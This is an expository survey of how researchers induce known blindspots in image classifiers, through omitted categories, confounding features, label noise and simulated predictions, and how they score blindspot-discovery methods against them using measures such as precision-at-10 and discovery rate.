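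A direct test would pretrain one network with zebras and another without, then fine-tune both on the same zebra-free images and compare them. None of the studies here does exactly this, but several come close. Su and colleagues replaced their randomly initialised ResNet-50 with one pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories, and the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen kinds shrank only from 30.3 to 28.0 points. The unseen kinds were not among those 1,000 categories, so the experiment shows that pretraining on other categories is a poor substitute for training on the missing kinds. It leaves open how much pretraining on the missing kinds would help.

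Some of CLIP's usual success on unfamiliar datasets seems to come from similar images in its pretraining data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) made CLIP unlearn types of image similar to those in its tests, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. With existing fine-tuning methods, the model lost more accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than it did without the unlearning. However, unlearning can remove more than its target, and the study concerned types of image more than categories of object.

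Fine-tuning can also make a model lose what it learned in pretraining. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained object detector, OWLv2, on a narrow set of categories and tested it on objects outside that set. Average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses an object or gives it the wrong name, dropped from 55.6 to 7.2. The detector still drew a box around about three quarters of the objects, so it had mostly lost the ability to name them. In three other comparisons, based on boxes alone, performance fell on categories the detectors had learned in pretraining but not on categories they had never learned.

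These results don't apply directly to zebras, because the lost categories had no place in the new task. A zebra is still an animal, and the network keeps learning what animals look like from the horses and cows in the fine-tuning set. Some of the apparent forgetting in classifiers may also be superficial. Bui and colleagues cite 2024 work that found much of it comes from mismatched score scales between the fine-tuned classes and the others, which a later adjustment can correct.

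The evidence suggests that excluding a category from the training images is an unreliable way to induce a blindspot in a fine-tuned model. The 50 failures of Plumb and colleagues fit this view because their networks were also pretrained, but the images were so simple that the pretraining may not have mattered.

### Side views of the heart

A chest X-ray experiment from 2026 avoids most of these obstacles. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, using training sets in which only 2% of the positive images were lateral views (X-rays taken from the side). Each training set had 1,000 images, so even if half were positive, only about ten showed an enlarged heart from the side. Each classifier was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained from random weights. A heart also has a different outline from the side than from the front, so the classifiers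 could learn only a limited amount about lateral views from the frontal images.

Liu and colleagues gave each test set 300 images and fixed the underperforming group's share at 20%, or 60 images. If the group had been as rare in the test set as in training, a discovery method would have had at most about six images to find. They repeated the experiment 100 times with resampled training and test sets, so the outcome did not depend on which few lateral images a single training set contained.

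The 2% applies only to patients with an enlarged heart. If lateral views remained common among the other patients, the angle of the X-ray became a clue that the heart was normal, much as white fur became a clue that an animal was a cat. The classifier could fail on lateral views because it was trained on too few enlarged hearts seen from the side, because it learned to associate the side view with a normal heart, or both.

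## Tying a category to a misleading feature

Researchers can also deliberately create a misleading association by choosing which images go into the training set. Suppose a classifier must decide whether a photograph contains a bird, and nearly all the training birds appear against the sky, while few of the other pictures show any. Sky then predicts the label well even though it does not define a bird, which makes it a confounding feature. A classifier that relies on it will miss birds on the ground and report birds in pictures of empty sky. Eyuboglu and colleagues use this example to introduce *Domino*. They call the resulting blindspot a correlation slice, and 706 of their 1,235 settings with trained models contain one.

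Let Y be 1 for pictures with a bird and 0 for the rest, and let C be 1 for pictures with sky and 0 for the rest. The blindspot consists of the images on which the two disagree:

S = 1[C ≠ Y]

The right-hand side equals 1 when C and Y differ and 0 when they match. This puts birds without sky and sky without birds into one set, although most people would describe them separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues treat collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one as two slices in their formal statement of the problem, but as one slice in their recipe for building datasets. Birds without sky lead to missed birds, and sky without birds leads to false alarms, which helps to explain why simply sorting images by label and prediction is a strong baseline for finding both groups.

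### Choosing the strength of the correlation

If a collection has annotations for both the label and the feature, researchers can set the correlation between them by discarding images. Eyuboglu and colleagues chose target correlations α between 0.2 and 0.8, where 0 means that C and Y are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree. They first fix the number of images to keep, n, and the shares that should have Y = 1 and C = 1. The number of images with both is then

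n(Y=1, C=1) = α(n − 1) s_Y s_C + n(Y=1) n(C=1) / n

The last term is the number expected if label and feature were unrelated, and the first term adds the excess that produces the correlation. Subtracting the number of bird images with sky from the total number of bird images gives the number without sky, and subtracting it from the total number of sky images gives the number without a bird. The rest of the n images have neither.

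In the formula, s_Y and s_C are standard deviations. A yes-or-no variable that is 1 in a share μ of the images has a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)). If half of 10,000 images contain a bird and half contain sky, both standard deviations are 0.5. For α = 0.6, the number of images with both a bird and sky is then 0.6 × 9,999 × 0.25 + 2,500, or about 4,000.

| | Sky | No sky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
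| Bird | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| No bird | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

Label and feature disagree in 2,000 images, or 20%.

The appendix to *Domino* leaves out the square root and prints μ(1 − μ), which is the variance. This may be a misprint, but using the formula as printed in this example would give 2,875 birds with sky and a correlation of 0.15 instead of 0.6.

### Complete confounding

When half the images have the label and half have the feature, the label and feature disagree in (1 − α)/2 of the images. This share falls from 40% at α = 0.2 to 10% at α = 0.8. At α = 1 it is zero, so complete confounding leaves combinations out of the training set, here birds without sky and sky without birds. The training set of black dogs and non-black cats used by Lakkaraju and colleagues was an example.

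Plumb and colleagues left single narrow combinations out of the training data without inducing a blindspot. Complete confounding (α = 1) removes far more, leaving no image that could contradict the sky rule. The correct rule, "contains a bird", then fits the training labels no better than "contains sky".

When confounding is complete, images with the same mix as the training set include none from the blindspot, so a discovery method that searches them has nothing to find. The researchers have to add images from elsewhere in which the category and the misleading feature disagree.

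### Why the strength matters

In the balanced example, a classifier that relies only on sky is right whenever label and feature agree, so its accuracy is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.2, that is 60%. The other 40% of the images keep the training loss high, and learning what birds look like is a good way to lower it. At α = 0.8, the sky rule is right on 90% of the images, so learning what birds look like lowers the loss less.

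According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, once a network can use the confounding feature to classify most images correctly and confidently, the loss on those images flattens out. Those images then provide little further signal for learning the features that define the class, and the network tends to overfit the few remaining images.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Researchers placed a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog photographs. They then trained the same small network from scratch several times, each time with a different share of the dogs marked. As the share rose, accuracy fell on dogs without the square and on ships with it, the two cases where the square and the category did not match.

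The pattern also holds for features less conspicuous than a coloured square. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used handwritten digits with thick or thin strokes, chest X-rays of men and women, and eye scans, and found that reliance on the confounding feature depended on how strong the confounding was. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared the image regions that mattered to a classifier with those that mattered to a second network trained to recognise the confounding feature. The overlap increased with the strength of the association between the feature and the category in the training data.

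In extreme cases, a classifier may ignore the true category altogether. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares datasets in which both kinds of disagreement between the category and the confounding feature are rare with datasets in which only one kind is rare, which makes the correlation weaker. Classifiers did worse on the first type. Some averaged about 50% accuracy across the four combinations of category and feature and scored almost 0% on the worst, as they would if they used only the confounding feature.

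At the low end of the range, the correlation may be too weak to cause a blindspot. Eyuboglu and colleagues screened out such cases with their 10-point accuracy threshold. Even among the settings they kept, blindspots were particularly hard to discover when α was low.

### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known confounded dataset is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest. The test set splits each class equally between water and land backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have too few images to estimate accuracy reliably.

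MetaShift applies the same idea to unaltered photographs, with most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. The correlation between label and background is about 0.87 in Waterbirds and 0.66 in this version of MetaShift, so MetaShift is closer to the worked example. *CB-SLICE* trained an ordinary network on each dataset and measured its accuracy on images held back from training.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
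|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 83.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.1% |
| Cats indoors | 745 | 96.4% |
| Cats outdoors | 150 | 68.0% |
| Dogs indoors | 150 | 76.0% |
| Dogs outdoors | 745 | 96.0% |

All four disagreeing groups are blindspots by the 10-point standard. The figure for waterbirds on land is rough, since it comes from only 44 images. Cats show a larger gap than either kind of bird, despite the weaker correlation. A stronger correlation does more harm, all else being equal, but it doesn't predict which of two datasets will produce the worse blindspot.

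The length of training also affects how deep the blindspot is. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, was 93.8%, and its accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but it still misclassified many new images of the exceptions. Researchers can therefore create a deeper blindspot from the same images by stopping training early.

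Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss and therefore requires a group label for each training image. After one pass, this network reached 86.0% accuracy on its worst group. The 240 disagreeing images held enough information to learn the true category and do far better than 6.7%, but ordinary training gave them too little weight.

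### Blond men

The other standard example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits annotated with 40 attributes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair, with the person's sex as the confounding feature. The collection already contained this confounding, so they didn't have to induce it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Dark | 71,629 | 66,874 |

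The network's average accuracy was 94.8%, but it classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly. That group must be the blond men, because that many errors in any of the other three groups would have lowered the average well below 94.8%.

The correlation behind this failure, between being blond and being a woman, is only about 0.31, but that is close to the maximum for this dataset. Because only 15% of the people are blond while 58% are women, the correlation could not exceed 0.36 even if no men were blond. The same α can therefore reflect a stronger or weaker link depending on how common the label and the feature are, and α can reach 1 only if they are equally common.

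The rule C ≠ Y also works badly here. It would count both blond men and dark-haired women as the true blindspot, but the real blindspot is blond men, who appear in only 2% of the selected images. The other 98% show dark-haired women. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, the average accuracy implies that the network classified at least 88% of those women correctly.

Subsampling could balance the data, but it would shrink the training set. A balanced set with α = 0.6 needs blond men to make up 10% of the images. Only 1,387 are available, so the set can have at most 13,870 images, less than a tenth of the original training set.

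Swapping the label and the feature nearly removes the failure. When *CB-SLICE* trained an ordinary network to tell men from women on the same portraits, the network correctly classified 95.6% of blond men and 98.9% of other men. This is plausibly because a face offers many clues to a person's sex, so the network relies less on hair colour. To make hair colour a stronger cue for this task, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) heavily skewed the training data so that most blond people were women and most others were men. It then tested the network on blond men and non-blond women.

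### The feature or the rarity

Images that contradict a strong correlation are rare, and rarity can cause failures by itself, so it is hard to tell whether the correlation or the rarity is to blame. An experiment in *CB-SLICE* illustrates this with images of two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, whose sum the network has to give. The researchers coloured 225 of the 250 training images of the pair (1, 1) red, leaving 25 uncoloured. An ordinary network then got 100% of the red pairs right, but only 35.7% of the uncoloured ones.

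Reliance on colour could explain why the network failed on the uncoloured (1, 1) pairs, but so could having only 25 of them in training. The researchers also cut the pair (2, 2) to 25 training images, without giving it any special colour, and the network got no (2, 2) pairs right. The same doubt applies to the 56 waterbirds on land.

Liu and colleagues induced confounding in a classifier for collapsed lungs by training it on data with a correlation of 0.7 between healthy lungs and support devices such as tubes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the opposite link in hospital data, where most collapsed lungs came with a drain. A classifier that associates devices with healthy lungs is therefore unlikely to have learned this from the usual pattern of treatment. However, any failures on collapsed lungs with devices could also occur because such cases are rare in the training data.

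### Planted signals and explanation methods

A more direct check is to add the feature to an image and see whether the prediction changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used this check in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. In one case, they trained a network to sort hand X-rays by bone maturity and put the tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

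If j is the class that goes with the planted signal, their spurious score for a classifier f is

P[f(x with the signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j]

A model's score for a signal and a class j is computed on images that lack the signal and that the model assigns to other classes. It is the share of those images that switch to class j when the signal is added. A model counted as reliant on a signal if its score was above 0.85, while the comparison models had to score below 0.1 for every signal and every class. Rarity cannot explain a high score, because each image is compared with itself and only the signal changes. The method requires a feature that researchers can add cleanly, which is easier with a tag than with a person's sex.

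Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation method on models with known flaws. One highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction, another measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a class, and the third lists the most influential training images. Pixel highlighting and the concept method could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but neither worked well for the blur. Pixel highlighting also often marked the tag in models that did not rely on it. None of the three methods reliably exposed a signal that the user had no reason to test for.

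The researchers then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those not warned about planted signals, the median rating for a flawed model was 3 with any of the explanation methods and 4 with no explanation. Among those warned, only users of the concept method clearly rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on signals unknown to the user, and argues that some of these methods may be effective.

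## Wrong labels, and checking that the model fails as intended

The most reliable way to induce a blindspot is to train the classifier on wrong labels. Suppose again that the classifier detects whether a photograph contains an animal, and that researchers want it to fail on zebras. They label every zebra in the training and validation sets "no animal" and leave the other labels unchanged. The zebras in the test set keep their correct label. A classifier that fits its training labels will also classify the test zebras as "no animal", so its recall on them will be close to zero.

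Plumb and colleagues used this method in all their main experiments. When they left groups out of the training images, nothing in the data taught the network to treat those groups as exceptions. Wrong labels do teach this, because the network can reduce its training loss on zebras only by learning to treat them differently from horses.

The validation labels have to be wrong as well. In their photograph experiments, Plumb and colleagues selected the version of the network with the lowest validation loss. If the validation zebras had had correct labels, this rule would have favoured versions that still classified zebras as animals, such as those from early in training.

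*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) had already altered labels for a similar purpose. It tested a tool called Slice Finder on groups in which each label was flipped with a probability of 50%, because nobody knew the true weak groups in the real datasets. The paper describes this rate as the worst possible for accuracy. That is right if the test labels contain the same errors, because when the rate is above 50%, a model can learn to predict the flipped labels. If the test labels are correct, accuracy can keep falling as the rate rises to 100%.

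### How many of the labels must be wrong

Plumb and colleagues tried different rates of mislabelling on the same 50 synthetic settings in which leaving images out had failed. When they mislabelled every image in the chosen groups, the network learned all the intended blindspots in all 50 settings. It did so in 36 settings when they flipped each label with a probability of 50%, and in only 5 when the probability was 30%.

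A short calculation suggests why 30% achieves so little. Suppose that a share α of a group's labels are wrong, and that the network can recognise the group. If its confidence in the correct class is p for each of these images, its average loss on them is

L(p) = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

The training loss on the group is lowest at p = 1 − α. With two classes, the network chooses whichever has a confidence above 0.5. At α = 0.3, the loss is lowest when confidence in the correct class is 0.7, so the network still answers correctly. At α = 0.5, the group's labels favour neither answer, and the outcome may depend on what the network has learned from other images. The training loss favours the wrong answer only when α is above 0.5.

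The calculation assumes that the correct class is obvious from the image, as it is with drawn squares, but medical images are often ambiguous. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) analysed the case in which some diseased patients in one group are labelled "healthy". If a model trained on correct labels would have confidence q that an image shows disease, mislabelling a share α of the diseased patients lowers that confidence to about (1 − α)q. At α = 0.3, the model's prediction switches from diseased to healthy for every image with q between 0.5 and 0.71. The same rate of label errors can therefore do much more harm when many images are borderline.

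This matters when comparing the synthetic settings with *Domino*, where Eyuboglu and colleagues used error rates of only 1% to 30%. They imitated labelling errors that are concentrated in one group, as when annotators from one country label street signs in another, or when an automatic labelling rule works only on images from one type of scanner. A blindspot of this kind is present in 327 of their 1,235 settings with trained models.

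The 5 successes in 50 do not mean that most of those 327 are invalid, because Eyuboglu and colleagues used real photographs and medical data, trained their networks from random weights instead of fine-tuning them, and kept only the settings that met their 10-point threshold. For photographs with noisy labels, they report 394 settings with simulated predictions but 287 with trained models. They do not explain the difference, but discarding failed attempts would lower the second number.

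Both recipes have become shared benchmarks. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) tested a new method on the 1,235 settings and on its own version of the synthetic images. Not all later work uses wrong labels; the known error groups in *CB-SLICE* come from misleading features and rare categories.

### Whether the network can recognise the group

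Wrong labels create a blindspot only if the network can tell which images belong to the group. Jones and colleagues express this with the law of total probability. If a stands for the group a patient belongs to, a network trained on the altered labels learns approximately

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) P(a | x)

The first factor is how often the training data give label y to images like x in group a, and the second is the probability that x comes from that group. If the image reveals the group, one term dominates and the network can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, it learns an average across groups. Suppose 10% of the positive images come from a group that looks no different from the other positives, and all the images in that group are mislabelled. The confidence that best fits the training labels is then 0.9 for every positive image, so there is no blindspot.

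To test this, Jones and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They did this for eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute, such as sex or age, each time training ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals. Networks trained to recognise the groups reached an AUC of only 0.64 for telling men from women in one set of eye scans, but at least 0.98 in two sets of chest X-rays. Where this AUC was below 0.9, mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the easier the mislabelled group was to recognise, the more accuracy fell for that group, while the other group was mostly unharmed. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), the networks mostly stayed accurate on groups that were hard to recognise because they applied the same correct rule to them as to the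 unaltered patients, who far outnumbered the mislabelled ones.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, also tested the effects of group size and wrong validation labels. Their network classified mammograms as showing dense or non-dense breast tissue. In one group at a time, they relabelled as non-dense 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. The groups were the images from each of three scanner makers, which a network could tell apart perfectly, and a random third of the images, which it could not tell from the rest. The last three columns of the table give recall for dense tissue within the altered group.

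| Altered group | Share of images | Original labels | Wrong training labels | Wrong training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

Wrong training labels alone lowered recall on Fujifilm images by 17 points, so a 30% label error rate can create a substantial gap when the group is recognisable and many of its images are near the boundary between classes. The random third never became a blindspot, because its recall fell to 0.826 but recall on the other two thirds fell by the same amount.

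The validation labels mattered most for Hologic. Stanley and colleagues used the validation set to choose the score threshold above which the network calls tissue dense, allowing 10% of non-dense images to exceed it. When the validation labels were wrong, many high-scoring dense images counted as false alarms, which raised the threshold. The network's recall then fell to 0.518 on Hologic images, compared with more than 0.8 on images from the other two makers.

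### Checking the trained model

Whether a network learns the intended blindspot depends on the label error rate, the images and the group, so researchers have to check each trained network before using it to test a discovery method. If the network has not learned the blindspot, a method that correctly returns nothing will be scored as having missed it.

In their synthetic tests, Plumb and colleagues confirmed that accuracy was about 99% on images outside the intended blindspots and close to zero inside them. The near-zero accuracy shows that the model fails on practically all the images in the blindspots. The 99% accuracy leaves little room for unintended blindspots, but does not exclude a very narrow one. For example, a blindspot defined by seven yes-or-no features, each present half the time, would cover only 1 image in 128, or 0.8%. Since the software draws every image from a known list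 of features, researchers can also check individual combinations. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), a forerunner of these tests, used labels to impose a chosen rule on a network, then checked unseen images from each of 12 combinations of features to confirm that the network had learned the rule.

Such a strict standard isn't possible with real photographs. Plumb and colleagues trained networks on COCO to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. They tried to induce one, two or three blindspots in each network, with ten settings for each combination of task and number of blindspots, or 90 in all. Each blindspot was either broad, defined by one object ("zebras"), or narrow, defined by one object and the presence or absence of a second ("elephants with people", "bicycles without a backpack"). They chose this property, which they call specificity, at random for each blindspot and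 required at least 100 training images for the narrow ones.

They kept a setting only if recall inside every intended blindspot was at least 20 percentage points lower than outside. Although every training label in the chosen groups was wrong, only 65 of the 90 settings passed. In a smaller experiment on Open Images, another large image collection, the network separated birds from other animals, and each blindspot was a whole kind of bird, such as chickens. They kept 48 of those 49 settings.

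The difference is consistent with a network needing to recognise a group in order to fail on it. The network can fail on chickens just by learning to recognise them, but to fail on elephants with people, it must learn to label an elephant as an animal only when no person is present, and the person may be small or partly hidden.

### How discarding failures skews the comparison

Dropping the failed settings is necessary, but the settings that remain are no longer a random sample. Plumb and colleagues wanted to know whether discovery methods do worse when a model has more blindspots, and whether they do worse on narrow ones. They chose the number and narrowness of blindspots independently so that they could measure each effect separately, but the two were related among the blindspots that the networks learned.

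| Intended blindspots per model | Settings kept | Narrow share of induced blindspots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 19 of 30 | 0.40 |

Suppose a method finds 60% of broad blindspots and 40% of narrow ones, however many blindspots the model has. With the shares of broad and narrow blindspots in the table, it would find 49% of the blindspots in models with one and 52% in models with three. The method would seem to improve slightly as the number of blindspots grows, but only because a larger share of them are broad.

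Plumb and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that networks are less likely to learn narrow blindspots when they have several to learn. If narrow blindspots were just harder to induce, and each blindspot succeeded or failed independently of the others, the narrow share might differ from one half but would be the same in all three rows. The evidence for an interaction between blindspots is weak, however. The retained settings contain only 26 blindspots in the first row and 57 in the last, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. Either way, using the retained settings distorts the comparison.

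To fix this, Plumb and colleagues built new settings that vary one factor and hold the other fixed. To study the number of blindspots, they used only broad ones. They first found 22 object categories in which they could induce a single blindspot, then used these to make 22 settings with one blindspot, 30 with two and 30 with three. The networks learned every intended blindspot in all 82 settings. To study specificity, they gave each model one blindspot and compared the same 22 broad blindspots with 48 narrow ones.

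This separates the two effects but narrows the conclusions. The first comparison concerns only broad blindspots, and the second only models with a single blindspot. Some selection also remains, because only 48 of the 60 attempts to induce narrow blindspots succeeded. If the other 12 involved groups that a network has trouble recognising, those groups might also have been the hardest for a discovery method to find.

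### When part of the group causes the whole gap

Plumb and colleagues warn about unrecorded subgroups, and their warning applies to induced blindspots too, because a setting can pass the 20-point test for the wrong reason. Suppose the intended blindspot is elephants with people, and the test set contains 100 such pictures. In 25 of them someone is riding the elephant, but the annotations do not record this.

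| Images | Number | Recognised as containing an animal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person riding the elephant | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Person elsewhere in the picture | 75 | 69 | 92% |
| All elephants with people | 100 | 70 | 70% |

If recall on other animals is 92%, the gap is 22 points and the setting passes. But the network really fails on ridden elephants. A method that returned exactly those 25 pictures would be right, yet under the answer key it would be scored as finding only a quarter of the blindspot. Requiring accuracy close to zero, as in the synthetic tests, prevents this problem because the network must then fail on nearly the whole group.

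The Waterbirds dataset, which consists of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, may contain a real case. Researchers usually treat landbirds on water as one of its known error groups, although networks classify about 80% of them correctly. *CB-SLICE* traced one set of errors in this group to networks wrongly predicting that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, as are all the medium-sized birds shown on a lake. The water background and the apparent size together seem to cause these errors, so "landbirds on water" describes them too broadly.

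### Simulating the predictions

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried an approach that requires no training. They kept the real images and labels but replaced the classifier with random numbers. For each image, a program draws a confidence between 0 and 1 from one of four beta distributions, whose shapes are each set by two parameters. The program picks the distribution based on the image's label and whether the image belongs to the chosen slice.

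The researchers set the curves to produce a chosen sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of negative images classified correctly). Both were 0.4 inside the slice. Outside it, both were 0.75 for photographs and 0.8 for medical data. For example, the density f(p) = 2p works for positive photographs outside the slice because three quarters of its area lies above 0.5. Because sensitivity and specificity are equal, accuracy on photographs is about 40% inside the slice and 75% outside, whatever the mix of labels.

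Simulation lets researchers set the size of the gap, so they have no failed inductions to discard. Errors outside the slice are random, so another coherent blindspot is unlikely, though some small groups may have high error rates by chance. Errors inside the slice are also random, so a hidden subgroup is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Eyuboglu and colleagues produced 1,603 simulated settings this way, including 352 with misleading correlations in chest X-rays, twice as many as with trained models.

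This approach leaves no network to inspect, so the many discovery methods that search the classifier's own representation have to use one from another model. The errors also differ from those of a trained network. A blurred photograph or a tiny object is no more likely to be misclassified than any other image with the same label and slice membership, and performance changes abruptly at the edge of the slice. A quarter of the photographs outside the slice are misclassified at random, and a discovery method has to distinguish the slice from these scattered errors.

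## Scoring a method against known blindspots

Once researchers know which images make up a model's blindspots, they can compare those images with the sets a discovery method returns. According to Plumb and colleagues, the original tests of Barlow and Spotlight made no such comparison and measured only the error rate or the size of the returned sets.

Neither number measures whether the images have anything in common. In the hypothetical test set of car photographs, a set of all 50 errors would have an error rate of 100%, although only 30 of them show vintage cars. The correct answer, a set of exactly the 40 vintage cars, would be smaller and have an error rate of 75%.

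### Precision among the top ten images

Eyuboglu and colleagues use a score called precision-at-10. Many discovery methods rank images by how well they fit each returned set. Researchers take the ten best-fitting images and calculate the share that belongs to the true blindspot. If a method returns several sets, they keep the best result. *FACTS* (2023), which introduced a discovery method for misleading correlations, extends the score to models with several true blindspots:

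Precision@10 = (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ |Ψ̂ₖ⁽¹⁰⁾ ∩ Ψₘ| / 10

Here Ψₘ is one of the M true blindspots, Ψ̂ₖ is one of the returned sets, and Ψ̂ₖ⁽¹⁰⁾ contains its ten best-fitting images. The bars denote the number of images in a set, and ∩ denotes the images that two sets share. Eyuboglu and colleagues run the method on validation images, then apply the learned groups to separate test images and score those. A grouping that works only on the images the method searched therefore doesn't raise its score.

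*FACTS* argues that ten images are few enough for a person to inspect and, if precision is high, probably represent the failure. But a score based on ten images ignores the rest of the ranking, which may be worse. Yu and colleagues also report average precision, which covers the whole ranking and falls when images from the true blindspot appear low in it. In their settings with noisy labels, Domino scored 51.7% on the top ten images and 50.0% on the top 25, but its average precision was 31.3%.

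Keeping the best match also favours methods that return many sets. Suppose a tenth of all images belong to the true blindspot, and a program picks sets of ten images at random. A single set has an average precision of 0.1, but the best of 20 independent sets averages about 0.3, and the best of 1,000 about 0.5. Real methods can return that many. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a method that tags images with attributes and lists the combinations on which a model does badly. It listed 1,086 combinations for one classifier of five kinds of bear. Because these sets overlap, they give a smaller advantage than 1,086 independent sets would, but still give one.

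Plumb and colleagues limited each method to ten sets in their synthetic tests. *CB-SLICE* compared methods less evenly. It chose between 2 and 20 sets for most existing methods, but let HiBug2's algorithm determine its own number. *HiBug2* notes that discovery methods work so differently that direct comparisons are difficult, and calls for a standard benchmark.

### Belonging to a blindspot and covering it

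Plumb and colleagues score whole sets instead of the top ten images. They begin with blindspot precision, the share of a returned set that comes from a given true blindspot:

BP(Ψ̂ₖ, Ψₘ) = |Ψ̂ₖ ∩ Ψₘ| / |Ψ̂ₖ|

A returned set "belongs to" a blindspot if the share of its images that come from that blindspot is at least a threshold λₚ, which is 0.8 in the synthetic tests. When the blindspot is rare, a looser standard, such as beating chance, would accept sets made up mostly of images from outside it. In results from Sohoni and colleagues on Waterbirds and CelebA, as few as one in seven of the returned images came from the true blindspot. A person looking at such a set would have trouble seeing what the blindspot images had in common.

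A set of images with high precision can still be misleading. If a classifier fails on all zebras, a set showing only zebras with people has perfect precision but makes the problem look narrower than it is. Plumb and colleagues found examples of this among the pictures published with *Domino*. In one, the true blindspot was people wearing glasses, but the returned images showed men wearing glasses. A developer might wrongly conclude that the model was biased by gender.

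The scoring therefore also needs recall, the share of the true blindspot that the method returned. Plumb and colleagues calculate it over all the sets that belong to the blindspot. If Uₘ is the union of those sets (every image that appears in at least one of them), then blindspot recall is

BR(Ψₘ) = |Uₘ ∩ Ψₘ| / |Ψₘ|

The method "covers" the blindspot if this is at least a second threshold, λᵣ. Using the union lets a method get full credit for returning "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately. Each set is only part of the answer, but a person who sees both can conclude that the classifier fails on zebras.

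Such splits also occur in real data. Plumb and colleagues examined a network that did badly on images of ties without people. Some of these images showed cats wearing ties, and the network's representation separated them from the rest, so a clustering algorithm would probably return them as a separate set.

The score is based on the optimistic assumption that a person will always recognize which sets are parts of the same blindspot. In the user study by Johnson and colleagues, three people often described the same set in three different ways. Somebody looking through ten sets may not notice that four of them belong together.

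Two further scores summarise the result for a whole model. The discovery rate is the share of the M true blindspots that the method covers, and the false discovery rate is the share of the K returned sets that belong to no true blindspot:

DR = (1/M) Σₘ 1[BR(Ψₘ) ≥ λᵣ]

FDR = (1/K) Σₖ 1[maxₘ BP(Ψ̂ₖ, Ψₘ) < λₚ]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

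### A worked example

Suppose a model has two true blindspots, one with 100 images and one with 80. A discovery method returns three sets, and no image appears in both A and B.

| Returned set | Images | From the first blindspot | From the second blindspot | From neither | Highest blindspot precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0.90 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.57 |

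With both thresholds at 0.8, A and B belong to the first blindspot. Together they contain 85 of its 100 images, so the method covers it, although neither set would be enough alone. C belongs to neither blindspot, which leaves the second with a recall of zero. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3.

With both thresholds at 0.5, C belongs to the second blindspot and contains 40 of that blindspot's 80 images, exactly the required half. The discovery rate rises to 1 and the false discovery rate falls to 0, even though the method returned the same images. If C had contained only 39 of the blindspot's images, the discovery rate would have stayed at 1/2.

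A discovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without its thresholds. Plumb and colleagues set both the precision and recall thresholds to 0.8 in their synthetic tests, but to 0.5 for photographs from COCO, because discovery is harder there. For Open Images, they kept the precision threshold at 0.5 and lowered the recall threshold to 0.3.

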